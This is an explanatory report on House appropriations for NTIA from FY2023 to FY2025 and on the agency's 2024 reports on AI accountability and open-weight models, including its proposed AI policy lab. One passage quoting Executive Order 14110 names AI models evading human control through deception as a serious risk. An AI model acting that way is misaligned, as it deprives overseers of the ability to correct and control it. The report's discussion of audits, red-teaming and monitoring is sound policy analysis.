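# House appropriations for NTIA and the agency's artificial intelligence policy reports

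## NTIA's budget and how the House subcommittee shapes it, to March 2024

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) is an agency of the US Department of Commerce that advises the President on communications and information policy. It also manages the radio frequencies that federal agencies use, runs a research institute for wireless technology, and distributes federal broadband grants. In 2024 it published two reports on artificial intelligence, one on holding AI systems accountable and one on models whose weights anyone can download. Congress funds NTIA's policy staff through a yearly appropriation, which was $62 million in fiscal year (FY) 2023. A US fiscal year runs from 1 October to 30 September and is named for the year it ends in. In the House, the appropriation starts in the Subcommittee on Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (the CJS subcommittee),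 whose bill also funds NASA, the FBI and the Census Bureau.

### Why a telecommunications agency works on AI

NTIA's claim to a role in AI rests on its position as a presidential adviser. Its governing statute, *47 USC 902*, authorizes it to serve as the President's "principal adviser on telecommunications policies" that bear on the nation's economic and technological advancement. NTIA's *FY 2025 Budget as Presented to Congress* (2024) describes the job more broadly, stating that the agency serves "by law as the President's principal advisor on information policy". The statute's clause on the adviser's role mentions only telecommunications, so "information policy" is NTIA's own reading of its mandate.

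That reading has some support. The agency's name includes the word "information", and under the U.S. Code its head is an Assistant Secretary for Communications and Information. A Department of Commerce order repeats the statutory wording on telecommunications and also authorizes the Assistant Secretary to promote commerce affected by "telecommunications and information systems". The question hardly matters for one of the two AI reports, because President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, directed NTIA to report on open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public. NTIA had begun the other project before that order. It opened an inquiry into AI accountability in April 2023 and received more than 1,400 comments, according to MeriTalk's *NTIA Sharing AI Accountability Recs Soon*.

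NTIA's AI work falls under an activity called Domestic and International Policies. The same staff cover consumer privacy, cybersecurity, online platforms and the internet's domain name system. They also present the administration's views to independent regulators such as the Federal Communications Commission, and represent the United States in international negotiations and standards bodies.

### Where NTIA's money comes from

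NTIA's yearly Salaries and Expenses appropriation pays for its policy staff, spectrum work, research and general operations. NTIA divided its FY2023 appropriation among five activities.

| Activity, FY2023 | Appropriation ($ million) | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic and International Policies | 15.565 | 49 |
| Spectrum Management | 9.975 | 29 |
| Advanced Communications Research | 13.893 | 31 |
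| Broadband Programs | 19.485 | 34 |
| Public Safety Communications | 3.082 | 7 |
| Total | 62.000 | 150 |

The policy activity thus had a quarter of the money and about a third of the positions. Not all of those positions were filled. NTIA reported 34 full-time-equivalent staff in the activity that year and $13.6 million in obligations, which are legal commitments to spend. Pay and benefits accounted for about $6.1 million of that, and most of the rest went to contracts and to services from other agencies.

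NTIA also receives money from other federal agencies. It charges them for managing their use of the radio spectrum, and its research arm, the Institute for Telecommunication Sciences, does engineering work for them for reimbursement. In FY2023 NTIA obligated $38.4 million from spectrum fees and $25.1 million from reimbursable projects, together more than the $43.0 million it obligated from its own appropriation. The appropriations law ties the fees to the costs of spectrum services and the institute's receipts to its research, so NTIA cannot draw on either as a general reserve to pay for a study of AI.

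The Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment program (BEAD), which Congress created in the 2021 infrastructure law, has about $42.5 billion to distribute, nearly 700 times NTIA's FY2023 appropriation. NTIA also has grant money for tribal broadband, digital equity, regional "middle mile" networks and wireless supply chains. All these programs have their own accounts, so their size is a poor measure of the agency's capacity for policy work, but they do explain much of what appropriators want to discuss with NTIA.

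### From request to law: fiscal year 2024

The budget cycle begins with the request, the amount the President asks Congress to provide. Each agency sends a detailed justification with it, and NTIA sent its *FY 2024 Budget as Presented to Congress* (2023) in March 2023. The administration requested $109.7 million for Salaries and Expenses and $7.6 million for a new account to repair and modernize NTIA's buildings. James (2024) put the total increase at 89.2 percent in the Congressional Research Service report *Overview of FY2024 Appropriations for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies (CJS)*. Little of the increase was for policy staff, since the request for Domestic and International Policies was about $17 million.

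In a normal year the CJS subcommittee then drafts a bill and amends it in a session called a markup. The full House Appropriations Committee holds its own markup and issues a committee report, which explains the figures and instructs the agencies. The Senate subcommittee and the Senate Appropriations Committee do the same with a separate bill. Negotiators from both chambers settle the differences, Congress passes a final text, and the President signs it. A joint explanatory statement accompanying the law sets out how agencies are to use the money.

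The House departed from this sequence in 2023. The subcommittee marked up its bill on 14 July, but the full committee never did, as James recounts. The subcommittee's chairman, Hal Rogers, introduced the bill as H.R. 5893, and a modified version appeared on 30 October as the House Rules Committee's *Text of H.R. 5893, Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Act* (2023). Instead of a committee report, the House Appropriations Committee issued a similar document, *Explanatory Materials for the Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill*. The House Rules Committee's comparison of the two versions shows that the earlier draft tied the Economic Development Administration's spending to "the report accompanying this Act", while the new text cited the explanatory materials and gave their web address.

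The House Appropriations Committee recommended $54 million for NTIA, $8 million below the FY2023 level and less than half of the request. Of that, the committee directed at least $20.8 million to the Office of Internet Connectivity and Growth, which leads the agency's broadband work, and up to $23.1 million to communications research.

Those two instructions would have left less money for the policy staff than the total suggests. If NTIA had spent the full research amount, about $10.2 million would have remained for policy, spectrum management and public safety communications, which together received $28.6 million in FY2023. The research amount was a ceiling ("up to"), so NTIA could have spent less, but holding research at its FY2023 level would still have left only $19.3 million for the other three, a cut of about a third.

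The Senate Appropriations Committee had already recommended, on 13 July, $60 million for Salaries and Expenses and $2 million for the new facilities account in its *Departments of Commerce and Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2024* (2023) (Senate Report 118-62). The House materials had no entry for the facilities account.

None of this was law when the fiscal year began on 1 October 2023. NTIA was running at an annual rate of $62 million under continuing resolutions, stopgap laws that keep agencies funded near the previous year's level. President Biden signed the *Consolidated Appropriations Act, 2024* (2024) on 9 March 2024. It provided $57 million for Salaries and Expenses, halfway between the two committees' figures, and adopted the Senate's $2 million for facilities.

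| Stage | Salaries and Expenses ($ million) | Facilities ($ million) | Total ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FY2023 enacted level | 62.0 | none | 62.0 |
| FY2024 request, March 2023 | 109.7 | 7.6 | 117.3 |
| Senate committee, July 2023 | 60.0 | 2.0 | 62.0 |
| House materials, October 2023 | 54.0 | none | 54.0 |
| FY2024 enacted level, March 2024 | 57.0 | 2.0 | 59.0 |

The operating account fell by 8 percent, while the Commerce Department as a whole lost 2.1 percent by James's count. But NTIA had carried $27.3 million of unspent money into FY2024, which could soften the cut. When it still expected $62 million for the year, it planned to obligate $21.8 million on Domestic and International Policies, well above the activity's yearly appropriation. The new $57 million also remained available until 30 September 2025, so NTIA could spread it over two years.

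### What report language can make an agency do

The NTIA paragraph of the FY2024 act provides the agency's $57 million as a single sum for "necessary expenses", without dividing it among the five activities or mentioning any policy subject. The committee reports and the joint explanatory statement contain that detail, and their instructions are known as report language.

An agency does not break the law merely by disregarding report language, which is not statute. Congress can give that language more legal force by citing it in the act. The FY2024 act requires the Economic Development Administration and NOAA, the weather and oceans agency, to follow its notice procedures if they deviate from certain amounts in the explanatory statement. NTIA's paragraph has no such clause, but section 4 of the act gives the whole statement the same effect, for allocating funds and implementing the law, as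 a joint statement from a formal House-Senate conference (Congressional Record, 2024).

Committees "direct" an agency when they expect compliance and "encourage" or "urge" it when they leave it more discretion. In its FY2024 materials, the House committee directed NTIA to run BEAD in a technology-neutral way, but only encouraged it to coordinate with other agencies on rural broadband.

Agencies mostly comply because they will need the same committees next year. The House Appropriations Committee described the process for moving money as resting on "comity", or mutual respect, between Congress and the executive branch. It warned that if this respect failed, it might write program limits into the law itself and take away the agencies' power to reallocate funds. That would be a serious loss for an agency with one lump sum and a handful of activities.

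### Moving money under section 505

Reprogramming means moving appropriated money to a different purpose within an account. The Senate Appropriations Committee measures the change against the bill and its explanatory statement, or against the administration's budget request where the committee has given no direction.

Section 505 of the FY2024 act requires an agency to notify the House and Senate Appropriations Committees 15 days before certain changes. An agency must give notice, regardless of cost, before it creates or eliminates a program, project or activity, relocates staff, reorganizes or renames an office, or contracts out work that federal employees do. It must also give notice before it adds money or people to a project for which Congress has denied or restricted funds.

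Changes to existing programs require notice when an increase exceeds $500,000 or 10 percent, whichever is less, or when a cut reaches 10 percent of a program's funding or personnel. Ten percent of the FY2023 budget for Domestic and International Policies is about $1.56 million, so the $500,000 limit would apply to an increase there. Public Safety Communications has $3.1 million, so an increase above roughly $308,000 would require notice. Moving money between accounts is harder because section 103 caps transfers at 5 percent of the account the money leaves and 10 percent of the account it enters, and also applies the section 505 procedures.

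The section requires notice and does not mention approval, but an agency that went ahead over a committee's objection would test the comity that the House committee described. The Senate committee also wanted agencies to submit reprogramming requests only for emergencies or for situations they could not have foreseen when they prepared their budgets. An executive order issued seven months after the budget request would seem to qualify.

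### AI in the FY2024 documents

Neither committee gave NTIA any instruction about AI. The House materials have nine headed paragraphs on the agency. Seven are about broadband, and the other two are about communications research and training for technology professionals from developing countries. Senate Report 118-62 has eight, with six about broadband, one about spectrum and one about the same training.

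Both committees did write about AI a few pages later, under the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement and standards agency. The House Appropriations Committee commended NIST for completing its AI Risk Management Framework, a voluntary guide for organizations that build or use AI. The Senate Appropriations Committee directed NIST to develop standards, metrics and tools for testing AI systems. Appropriators evidently knew that the Commerce Department worked on AI, and they associated that work with NIST.

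The timing limits what one can infer from the committees' silence on AI at NTIA. The Senate committee wrote in July 2023, three months before Executive Order 14110, and the House text is dated the day the President signed the order. NTIA's accountability inquiry was already public by then, but its assignment on open-weight models was not. The negotiators of the final law had four months to take account of that assignment, but their joint explanatory statement has no AI paragraph under NTIA either. The statement gave the language of Senate Report 118-62 the same weight as its own, but that report contains no AI instructions for NTIA.

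For FY2024, Congress set no funding amount, deadline or restrictions for NTIA's AI work. The agency could assign its existing policy staff to the two reports and pay them from the general appropriation, probably without notifying anyone, because the work fell within an activity that Congress already funded. Creating a separate AI office, however, would require a letter to both committees 15 days in advance, because section 505 covered new programs and reorganizations. NTIA was already planning such an office, a policy lab for which it requested money that same month.

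## The two AI reports of 2024

President Biden signed the FY2024 appropriation on 9 March 2024, and NTIA published the first of its two AI reports on 27 March. That report covered how companies that build or use AI can be held accountable for the results. In the second, published on 30 July, NTIA advised the President on whether the government should limit the release of open-weight models. NTIA addressed the recommendations in both reports to the federal government as a whole and requested no money for itself.

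### The accountability inquiry

In its April 2023 accountability inquiry, NTIA asked 34 questions about audits, certifications and other ways to show that an AI system deserves trust. The resulting *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024) attributes about 1,250 of the more than 1,400 comments to individuals and about 175 to organizations. Industry supplied roughly 48 percent of the organizations' comments, advocacy groups 37 percent, and academic and research bodies 15 percent.

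Nearly half of the individuals objected that companies were training generative AI on copyrighted work without permission, payment or credit. Goodman left that complaint largely to the Copyright Office and the Patent and Trademark Office, which had their own inquiries. More than 90 percent of the organizations instead stressed privacy and data protection, and many wanted more scrutiny for riskier systems. The organizations disagreed over whether the government should require audits or leave them to companies.

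### From disclosure to consequences

Goodman describes accountability as a chain from information to evaluation to consequences. It starts with companies disclosing how they built a system and what it can and cannot do. They can use a datasheet to describe the training data, a model card to give a model's intended uses and measured performance, and a system card to explain how several models work together in a product. Many developers already published such documents voluntarily, but the formats varied so much that readers could not easily compare systems.

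Evaluators then use this information to test the system. The company usually assesses it first, because its staff have the best access. Independent auditors can check that assessment, and red teams can attack the system to find its weaknesses. Goodman wanted audits to establish whether a system works as its maker claims in the setting where people use it. Auditors would also examine the quality of the data, the company's internal controls and its disclosures to the people affected.

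Finally, regulators, courts and customers act on the findings. Disclosure achieves little by itself if nobody can penalize a company for what it reveals.

An employer that uses AI to rank job applicants, for example, needs to know whether the people in the vendor's training data resemble its applicants and how the vendor guarded against bias. The vendor needs employers to report how they have adapted the tool and what has gone wrong. An independent auditor could compare the tool's results across groups of applicants and check whether the employer keeps monitoring them. If the audit revealed unlawful discrimination, the employer could drop the tool, a rejected applicant could sue, and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission could take action. The commission and three other federal bodies said in April 2023 that they would enforce existing law against discrimination by automated systems.

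Each stage has practical obstacles. Applicants may not know that software ranked them, and so have no reason to complain. An auditor may lack the data needed to test for bias. The HR Policy Association told NTIA that the government should not yet require outside audits in hiring, because mature standards for measuring bias and fairness did not exist.

### The eight recommendations

The agency's online summary, NTIA's *AI Accountability Policy Report* (2024), groups the eight recommendations under guidance, support and regulation.

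| Group | Recommendation to federal agencies | New money or new law? |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 1. Write guidelines for AI audits and auditors | Existing powers might suffice; NIST had related work under way |
| Guidance | 2. Standardize disclosures about AI systems | No new law needed, though one could speed the work |
| Guidance | 3. Advise on how liability rules apply to AI | None for the advice; courts or legislatures would change the rules |
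| Support | 4. Invest in people, data, computing power and testing tools | Both |
| Support | 5. Conduct and fund research on testing AI and tracing its outputs | Money, through existing and new programs |
| Regulation | 6. Require independent evaluation of high-risk systems as needed | New law for agencies that lack the power |
| Regulation | 7. Build capacity for risks that cross sectors | Probably money; new law if Congress creates a new body |
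| Regulation | 8. Require sound AI practices from contractors and grantees | Mostly existing purchasing power |

The fourth recommendation was the most direct request for money. Goodman urged Congress to fund the US AI Safety Institute, which NIST had just set up to test advanced models. Goodman also urged Congress to establish the National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of data and computing power that the National Science Foundation was already running as a pilot. A footnote mentioned the option of charging AI companies fees instead, but did not endorse it.

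The seventh recommendation could also be expensive. It envisaged national registries of high-risk AI systems and of audits, a database of harmful incidents, and reviews of some systems before release. Goodman left open whether an existing agency or a new one would do this work.

NTIA did not estimate the cost of any of its eight recommendations. They included two named candidates for funding, one at NIST and one at the National Science Foundation, but none at NTIA.

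### Whether audits should be mandatory

The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, objected that the report favored auditors and lawyers over the adoption of AI. Businesses had made similar complaints during the consultation. The US Chamber of Commerce's technology center estimated that an audit could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. Engine, an advocacy group for startups, warned that mandatory licensing would create a "regulatory moat" around large companies.

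Goodman argued that companies tend to judge themselves more leniently than outsiders would. One commenter, Protofect, said companies had little incentive to commission an external audit unless the law or their clients required one. The report therefore advised that federal policy should "not lean entirely on purely voluntary best practices". Goodman acknowledged there were too few auditors and standards to audit every high-risk system at once and suggested some requirements might start later. But requirements would also create demand for auditors and help the profession mature.

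On adoption, NTIA answered that informed buyers can choose between products on safety, and that companies would compete to satisfy them. The consultation did not settle the main point of dispute, which is whether that benefit exceeds the cost of audits. The Certification Working Group, for example, considered audit costs modest compared with the cost of developing a system. Goodman proposed to limit the expense by sharing standards, building on companies' internal checks and letting auditors ask specific questions instead of obtaining all the underlying data. Tying requirements to risk would spare many products, but a small company with a high-risk product would still have to pay.

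### The assignment on open-weight models

Section 4.6 of Executive Order 14110 directed the Secretary of Commerce, acting through the head of NTIA and consulting the Secretary of State, to hold a public consultation on models with widely available weights. The Secretary was then to send the President a report on the models' benefits and risks, with policy recommendations. NTIA requested comments in February 2024, received 332 and held two public events. It then published the report as *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024).

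Weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. A company that keeps them private can filter requests, watch for misuse and cut off a customer. Once it publishes them, users can retrain the model on new data, remove its safeguards and run it on their own machines, and the company cannot take the weights back. Mistral AI released its Mixtral 8x7B model through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system designed so that no single party controls it.

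The order limited the assignment to dual-use foundation models. By its definition, such a model:

- learns from broad data, generally without human labeling;
- has at least tens of billions of parameters;
- works in a wide range of contexts; and
- performs well, or would after easy modification, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy, or public health or safety.

The order gives three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically; and evading human control through deception. A model meets the definition even if its developer has added safeguards against these uses.

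The size requirement excluded many capable models, because NTIA treated 10 billion parameters as the minimum. Meta's Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperformed the older 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 on several benchmarks. Some biological design tools had only hundreds of millions of parameters.

### The marginal-risk test

Marginal risk is the risk that releasing weights adds, compared with closed models and other existing technology. NTIA set three conditions for counting a risk or a benefit as marginal:

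1. It is larger for open-weight models than for closed ones.
2. It is larger for dual-use foundation models than for smaller AI models and other technology, such as search engines.
3. It comes from future open-weight models, over and above those already in circulation.

The third condition matters mainly for proposals to restrict weights, because a ban cannot retrieve a model that people have already downloaded.

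NTIA adopted the test so that open-weight models would not face stricter rules than other systems with a similar balance of risks and benefits. Commenters generally supported the test, but it requires evidence that is hard to obtain, since researchers mostly study models that developers have already released. NTIA acknowledged that proof of a serious danger might come only after a model with the dangerous capability existed, and perhaps only after its release.

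### The risks and benefits NTIA weighed

The best-documented harm was sexual imagery. NTIA found that open models had already increased the marginal risk of AI-generated child sexual abuse material and nonconsensual intimate images. A user with a set of pictures can cheaply adapt an open model to produce such material, whereas the provider of a closed model can block such requests. Yet one of the models used, Stable Diffusion 1.5, has only 860 million parameters, far too few to meet the order's definition.

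Evidence was weaker for the risks that the order gave as examples. NTIA judged in 2024 that no model, open or closed, gave more help with weapons of mass destruction than people could find on the internet. Future models might give more, although an attacker would still need materials, equipment and laboratory skill. For cyberattacks, NTIA thought the most significant near-term risk was help with phishing and other deception. It barely discussed loss of human control, because the AI agents of the time could not carry out complex or open-ended tasks independently.

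Foreign governments could also adapt open American models for military and intelligence work without buying all the advanced chips needed to train their own, which would undercut US export controls. NTIA could not estimate how much open models would contribute to such programs.

NTIA gave considerable attention to the benefits of open models for research and security. Academics and other outsiders can inspect an open model, test its safeguards and look for bias without the developer's permission. Hospitals and banks can use one without sending confidential data to another company. Startups can build products on open models without paying for access to a closed one. However, NTIA doubted that open weights would increase competition much among the most advanced developers, given the cost of computing power. Wide use of American models abroad could also strengthen alliances and US influence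 over technical standards.

NTIA did not say which side of the ledger was larger. It considered the technology too changeable for such a judgment.

### Why NTIA advised against restrictions

NTIA compared three policies: restricting model weights, monitoring the models while preparing to respond, and accepting or promoting openness. It recommended monitoring and concluded that the evidence was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they never would be.

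A ban would have immediately hindered the research needed to assess the risks, and might have driven talent and investment to more permissive countries. The risks would remain if other countries continued to release capable models. Some commenters also argued that the First Amendment protects the publication of weights. NTIA noted that narrow restrictions on particular kinds of models might have fewer drawbacks, and it wanted the government to keep that option.

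NTIA was more enthusiastic about open models in its publicity than in its conclusion. In a press release headed "NTIA Supports Open Models to Promote AI Innovation", NTIA (2024) announced recommendations "embracing openness" but also calling for monitoring. NTIA (2024) used the more accurate phrase "Monitoring, But Not Mandating Restrictions" in a fact sheet issued the same day.

### Collecting evidence, evaluating it and acting

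NTIA's plan begins with collecting evidence. The government would encourage audits and disclosures, and require them where appropriate and lawful. It would collect evidence on closed models too, because their abilities tend to appear later in open ones. Agencies would do their own research and support outside researchers. For each risk, officials would choose indicators to track, a threshold for each indicator and a set of possible responses.

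Officials would then compare the evidence with the thresholds. NTIA wanted them to measure the "policymaking runway", the time between a capability appearing in leading closed models and appearing in open ones. They would also need better criteria than parameter counts for deciding which models deserved attention. NTIA listed ten factors, including the computing power used in training, the nature of the data and the number of people a model affects.

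If the risks substantially outweighed the benefits, the government would act. It could prohibit the release of certain weights, require licenses or limit access to approved researchers. It could also leave the model unrestricted and instead control dangerous materials or improve email filters, for instance.

An appendix applies the method to homemade weapons. The two indicators are how much training a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help and how easily that person can get the materials. If the task still requires a specialized doctorate and suppliers are heavily regulated, the template suggests no government action. If a specialized master's degree is enough and the materials are available from an unregulated specialty supplier, it suggests that the government consider restricting either the models or the materials. If an average person could make the weapon, it suggests restricting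 models even where suppliers are heavily regulated.

NTIA offered this as an illustration and left the actual thresholds to specialists. It also did not choose an agency to lead the monitoring. The plan described a method for deciding on restrictions, but someone else still had to build the system to apply it.

### The staff that monitoring would need

NTIA wrote that the "United States government does not currently have the capacity" to monitor and respond to many of these risks. It called for technical specialists with access to the models, social scientists to study economic and social effects, and policy analysts to help with decisions at home and abroad. It also called for lawyers to cover privacy, free speech, copyright, foreign policy and civil rights. For the weapons example, the government would also need people who understood both the relevant science and machine learning.

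NTIA expected monitoring across sectors to need "significant investment" but gave no headcount or budget for it. Its own policy activity had the equivalent of 34 full-time staff in FY2023, who also had many other subjects to cover. NTIA suggested continuing the hiring drive that Executive Order 14110 had begun and having agencies share their expertise. Agencies would also need secure storage for companies' confidential information.

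### Objections from both sides

According to NTIA's summary, supporters of limits wanted to stop malicious users from adapting powerful models and to keep hostile governments from building on them. They saw particular value in restricting models trained on biological data. Goodman noted that during the earlier inquiry, the Center for AI Safety had proposed certification before release for powerful AI systems, a rule that would presumably cover open-weight ones. The case for limits is stronger because a release cannot be reversed, so monitoring a released model can only inform decisions about later ones.

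Opponents of government intervention worried that even without a ban, monitoring could impose costs on companies, especially small ones, and compelled disclosures could expose trade secrets. A hands-off policy would rely on developers and researchers to find and reduce risks, and some developers already had procedures for doing so. Advocates of openness could also point to the record of open-source software. The Abundance Institute, in *NTIA Dual Use Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), cited a review in which 96 percent of code bases contained open-source code. That shows how much industry depends on shared code, but it is weaker evidence about model weights, which can give users capabilities that developers did not foresee.

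NTIA rejected the hands-off option because it would leave the government less able to understand new risks or prepare for them. Two advocacy groups responded on the day of publication. In *NTIA’s Report Rightly Recognizes Open Foundation Models’ Importance to America’s Economy* (2024), the Open Technology Institute welcomed NTIA's "broad approach" and its account of the benefits. Public Knowledge emphasized the finding that the evidence did not justify restrictions.

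### The gap between open and closed models in 2026

In 2024 NTIA expected open models to match the abilities of leading closed ones "within months or years". As of December 2026, the best open-weight models are Chinese and trail the strongest closed models by some months. Under NTIA's plan, officials would have about that long to notice a dangerous capability in a closed model, agree on a response and put it into effect. They would have longer only if developers let them test models before release.

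The effect of a US restriction also depends on where the leading open models come from. When NTIA wrote its report, many American open models were more advanced than most closed models from other countries, so a restriction could have withheld something that foreign users could not easily replace. It would withhold less now, so NTIA's warning that risks would persist if other countries did not adopt similar limits matters more, as do responses that do not depend on controlling weights, such as regulating dangerous materials and strengthening the systems that attackers might target.

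## The request for an AI policy lab and the House's answer, 2024 to early 2025

NTIA sent Congress its FY2025 request in March 2024, the month it published the accountability report. The agency requested $67 million, of which $65 million was for Salaries and Expenses and $2 million was for facilities. The only new program under Salaries and Expenses was an AI and Emerging Technologies Policy Lab, for which NTIA requested $3 million and four positions.

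### How the lab fitted into the request

When NTIA wrote the request, it was operating at an annual rate of $62 million. It added $5.6 million for pay raises and other rising costs and cut existing programs by the same amount, so the lab accounts for the whole difference between $62 million and the $65 million requested. But the FY2024 law reduced the operating account to $57 million that same month, so the small increase NTIA had planned reached the CJS subcommittee as an $8 million increase.

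NTIA proposed the lab under Domestic and International Policies, the budget activity that had produced the AI reports. It also proposed a $1 million cut to the same activity, which left a net program increase of $2 million.

| Domestic and International Policies | $ million | Positions |
|---|---|---|
| FY2023 level, continued into FY2024 | 15.565 | 49 |
| Pay raises and other cost adjustments | +1.614 | 0 |
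| AI and Emerging Technologies Policy Lab | +3.000 | +4 |
| Cut to policy research | −1.000 | 0 |
| FY2025 request | 19.179 | 53 |

The cut would have left less money for outside technical experts who follow the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for communications, and other standards bodies. Some of those experts watched for Chinese proposals that NTIA considered harmful. NTIA expected 60 percent of its positions to succeed at international meetings with the cut, and 75 percent without it. The trade was awkward because NTIA also justified the lab as a way to counter China and strengthen American leadership on new technologies.

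### What the lab was for

NTIA gave the lab four functions:

- original research on the social and economic effects of AI and other emerging technologies;
- policy responses, including recommendations, best practices and draft legislation;
- American leadership abroad on technology policy, including new international initiatives; and
- tools to supplement the policy work of academics, civil society groups and others.

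The lab was also supposed to help NTIA carry out Executive Order 14110. Its functions did not include tracking the capabilities of AI models, which became the main recommendation of the open-weight report four months later. The lab's researchers might have contributed to that tracking, but NTIA had not requested money for it.

NTIA planned to hire two data scientists and two computer scientists at grade 15, the top grade of the general federal pay scale, for $183,500 a year each. It expected the positions to be vacant for a quarter of their combined time in the first year, which lowered the salary cost to about $562,000. With benefits and other pay, staff would have cost roughly $776,000, about a quarter of the lab's budget. Much of the remaining $2.2 million would probably have gone to contractors, since spending on advisory services was to rise by about $1 million even after the cut to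 outside experts.

NTIA also wanted the lab to have expertise in law, economics, engineering, social science and business. With four technical hires, the agency would presumably have had to get most of that expertise from existing staff or contractors.

### Whether NTIA needed the money

NTIA told Congress that it "currently lacks capacity" to take the lead on policy for AI, quantum computing and similar new fields. At the time, it had just published a long report on AI and was working on another. Agencies write budget justifications to obtain money, and NTIA completed both reports without the lab, so the claim is more convincing for the continuing research that NTIA wanted the lab to do than for occasional reports.

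NTIA may have weakened its case by saying that it had begun work on the lab in 2024 and would continue with or without the increase.

| Share of the lab created | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With the $3 million | 40% | 80% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Without it | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |

NTIA did not define what would count as 20 or 40 percent of a lab. An appropriator looking for savings could reasonably conclude that refusing the money would only delay the project from 2027 to 2029.

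### How the administration presented the lab

The lab was a small part of the department's AI request. *The Department of Commerce Budget in Brief Fiscal Year 2025* puts the department's AI spending at $65 million and describes NIST's work, including the US AI Safety Institute, as central.

In *Statement of Gina M. Raimondo* (2024), the Commerce Secretary asked the Senate subcommittee on 15 May for an additional $62.1 million for AI, of which just under 5 percent was for the lab. Raimondo gave the lab one sentence and did not mention NTIA's accountability report or its unfinished study of open-weight models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which handles export controls, was to receive $8.9 million, almost three times as much as the lab, to collect reports from AI developers and cloud providers.

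On the same day, NTIA's head testified before a subcommittee of a different committee, House Energy and Commerce. In *Written Statement of Alan Davidson*, Davidson (2024) described the accountability report and said that the open-weight report was on track for July. He did not mention the lab, but the omission may mean little because that committee oversees NTIA's governing law, not its yearly appropriation. He did ask for broader legal authority to reflect NTIA's role in the digital economy, and noted that Congress had not reauthorized the agency in more than 30 years.

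The House CJS subcommittee held five budget hearings that spring. Davidson did not testify at any of them, so NTIA had no hearing of its own at which to explain why it needed a policy lab. Raimondo testified on 8 May for the whole Commerce Department, which was requesting $11.4 billion in discretionary funding.

### The House committee's recommendation

The full House Appropriations Committee issued its report, *Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2025* (House Report 118-582), on 11 July 2024. The report recommended $55 million for Salaries and Expenses, $10 million below the request and $2 million below the FY2024 enacted level. It also recommended $1.5 million for facilities, $500,000 below the request.

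The committee allowed up to $17 million for communications research, for which NTIA had requested $14.4 million, and told the agency to keep its broadband office at or above the FY2024 level. If NTIA had spent the full research amount and the $19.2 million it requested for broadband programs, it would have had $18.8 million left for policy, spectrum management and public safety communications, for which it had requested $31.4 million. Even if it had spent only the requested amount on research, those three activities would have been about $10 million short of the request.

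The NTIA section has ten headed paragraphs, six of them about broadband. It mentions neither the lab nor the accountability report. Its one paragraph on AI directs NTIA to include AI literacy in its digital literacy and skills programs. The committee encouraged the agency to cover the basic principles and uses of AI, along with its limitations, implications and ethics. The committee attached no money, deadline or reporting requirement to this direction.

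The directive would have affected NTIA's grant programs more than its policy staff. Two months earlier, Davidson had described more than $800 million in digital equity grants that NTIA was offering to states and territories, partly to teach digital skills. Another program, for minority communities, had already trained more than 15,000 people. Such courses could easily include AI lessons, which have little to do with the policy staff's work advising the President on AI regulation.

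For NIST, the committee supported AI research and measurement, encouraged work on detecting AI-generated audio, and backed evaluating, auditing and red-teaming AI for biological and cyber risks. Auditing was also a central subject of NTIA's accountability report, so the committee evidently saw some value in it, at least for technical work at NIST.

### Whether the committee rejected the lab

The committee's refusal does not show that its members considered the lab and disliked it. A committee can refuse a request without giving a reason, and its lower total would have made the lab hard to afford. The members were cutting most of the Commerce Department, and the committee described the bill as returning agencies and programs to "fiscal year 2022 levels, or lower". Pallone (2024), the senior Democrat on House Energy and Commerce, complained that the bill's initial allocation was over $4 billion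 below the current year's funding.

NTIA's operating account fared about as well as NIST, and better than several other parts of the department.

| Commerce Department agency or account | House recommendation, FY2025 ($ million) | Change from FY2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Economic Development Administration | 324.5 | −31% |
| Minority Business Development Agency | 55.0 | −19% |
| NTIA, Salaries and Expenses | 55.0 | −4% |
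| NIST | 1,415.0 | −3% |
| Census Bureau | 1,354.0 | −2% |

The committee also named work it opposed. Under NIST, a paragraph headed "Programs Not Supported" lists a climate center, a greenhouse gas program and a diversity initiative. Under NTIA, the committee told the agency not to approve state plans for BEAD, its largest broadband program, if the plans required or encouraged internet providers to charge specific rates. Members who objected to the lab could have added a similar sentence about it.

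The committee recommended "up to the request" for NIST's research on critical and emerging technologies, and could have endorsed the lab in the same words. It probably didn't because the lab was a low priority in a year of cuts. The committee's report includes no objection to the lab on principle.

The Democrats on the committee did not defend the lab either. In the minority views printed with the report, Rosa DeLauro and Matt Cartwright criticized cuts to law enforcement, climate science, trade agencies and economic development grants, among other things, but did not mention NTIA or AI. They had many larger losses to protest, so this too is weak evidence about the merits of a $3 million request.

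The committee could not have responded to the findings of NTIA's open-weight report, because NTIA published it on 30 July, 19 days after the House report. The committee could have commented on the accountability report or asked about the open-weight assignment, but neither project had its own budget line to prompt a remark.

### What Congress enacted in March 2025

The House bill never became law. NTIA began FY2025 under a continuing resolution, and on 15 March 2025 President Trump signed the Full-Year Continuing Appropriations and Extensions Act, 2025. The act continued the previous year's funding and conditions until 30 September, with listed exceptions. NTIA's operating account stayed at $57 million.

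| Stage | Salaries and Expenses ($ million) | Treatment of the lab |
|---|---|---|
| FY2024 enacted level | 57.0 | No separate funding |
| FY2025 request, March 2024 | 65.0 | $3 million and four positions |
| House committee, July 2024 | 55.0 | Not mentioned |
| FY2025 enacted level, March 2025 | 57.0 | No separate funding |

NTIA received more than the House committee had proposed, but its funding was unchanged. The amount was $10.6 million less than the $67.6 million NTIA had estimated its existing programs would need in FY2025, before any cuts and without the lab.

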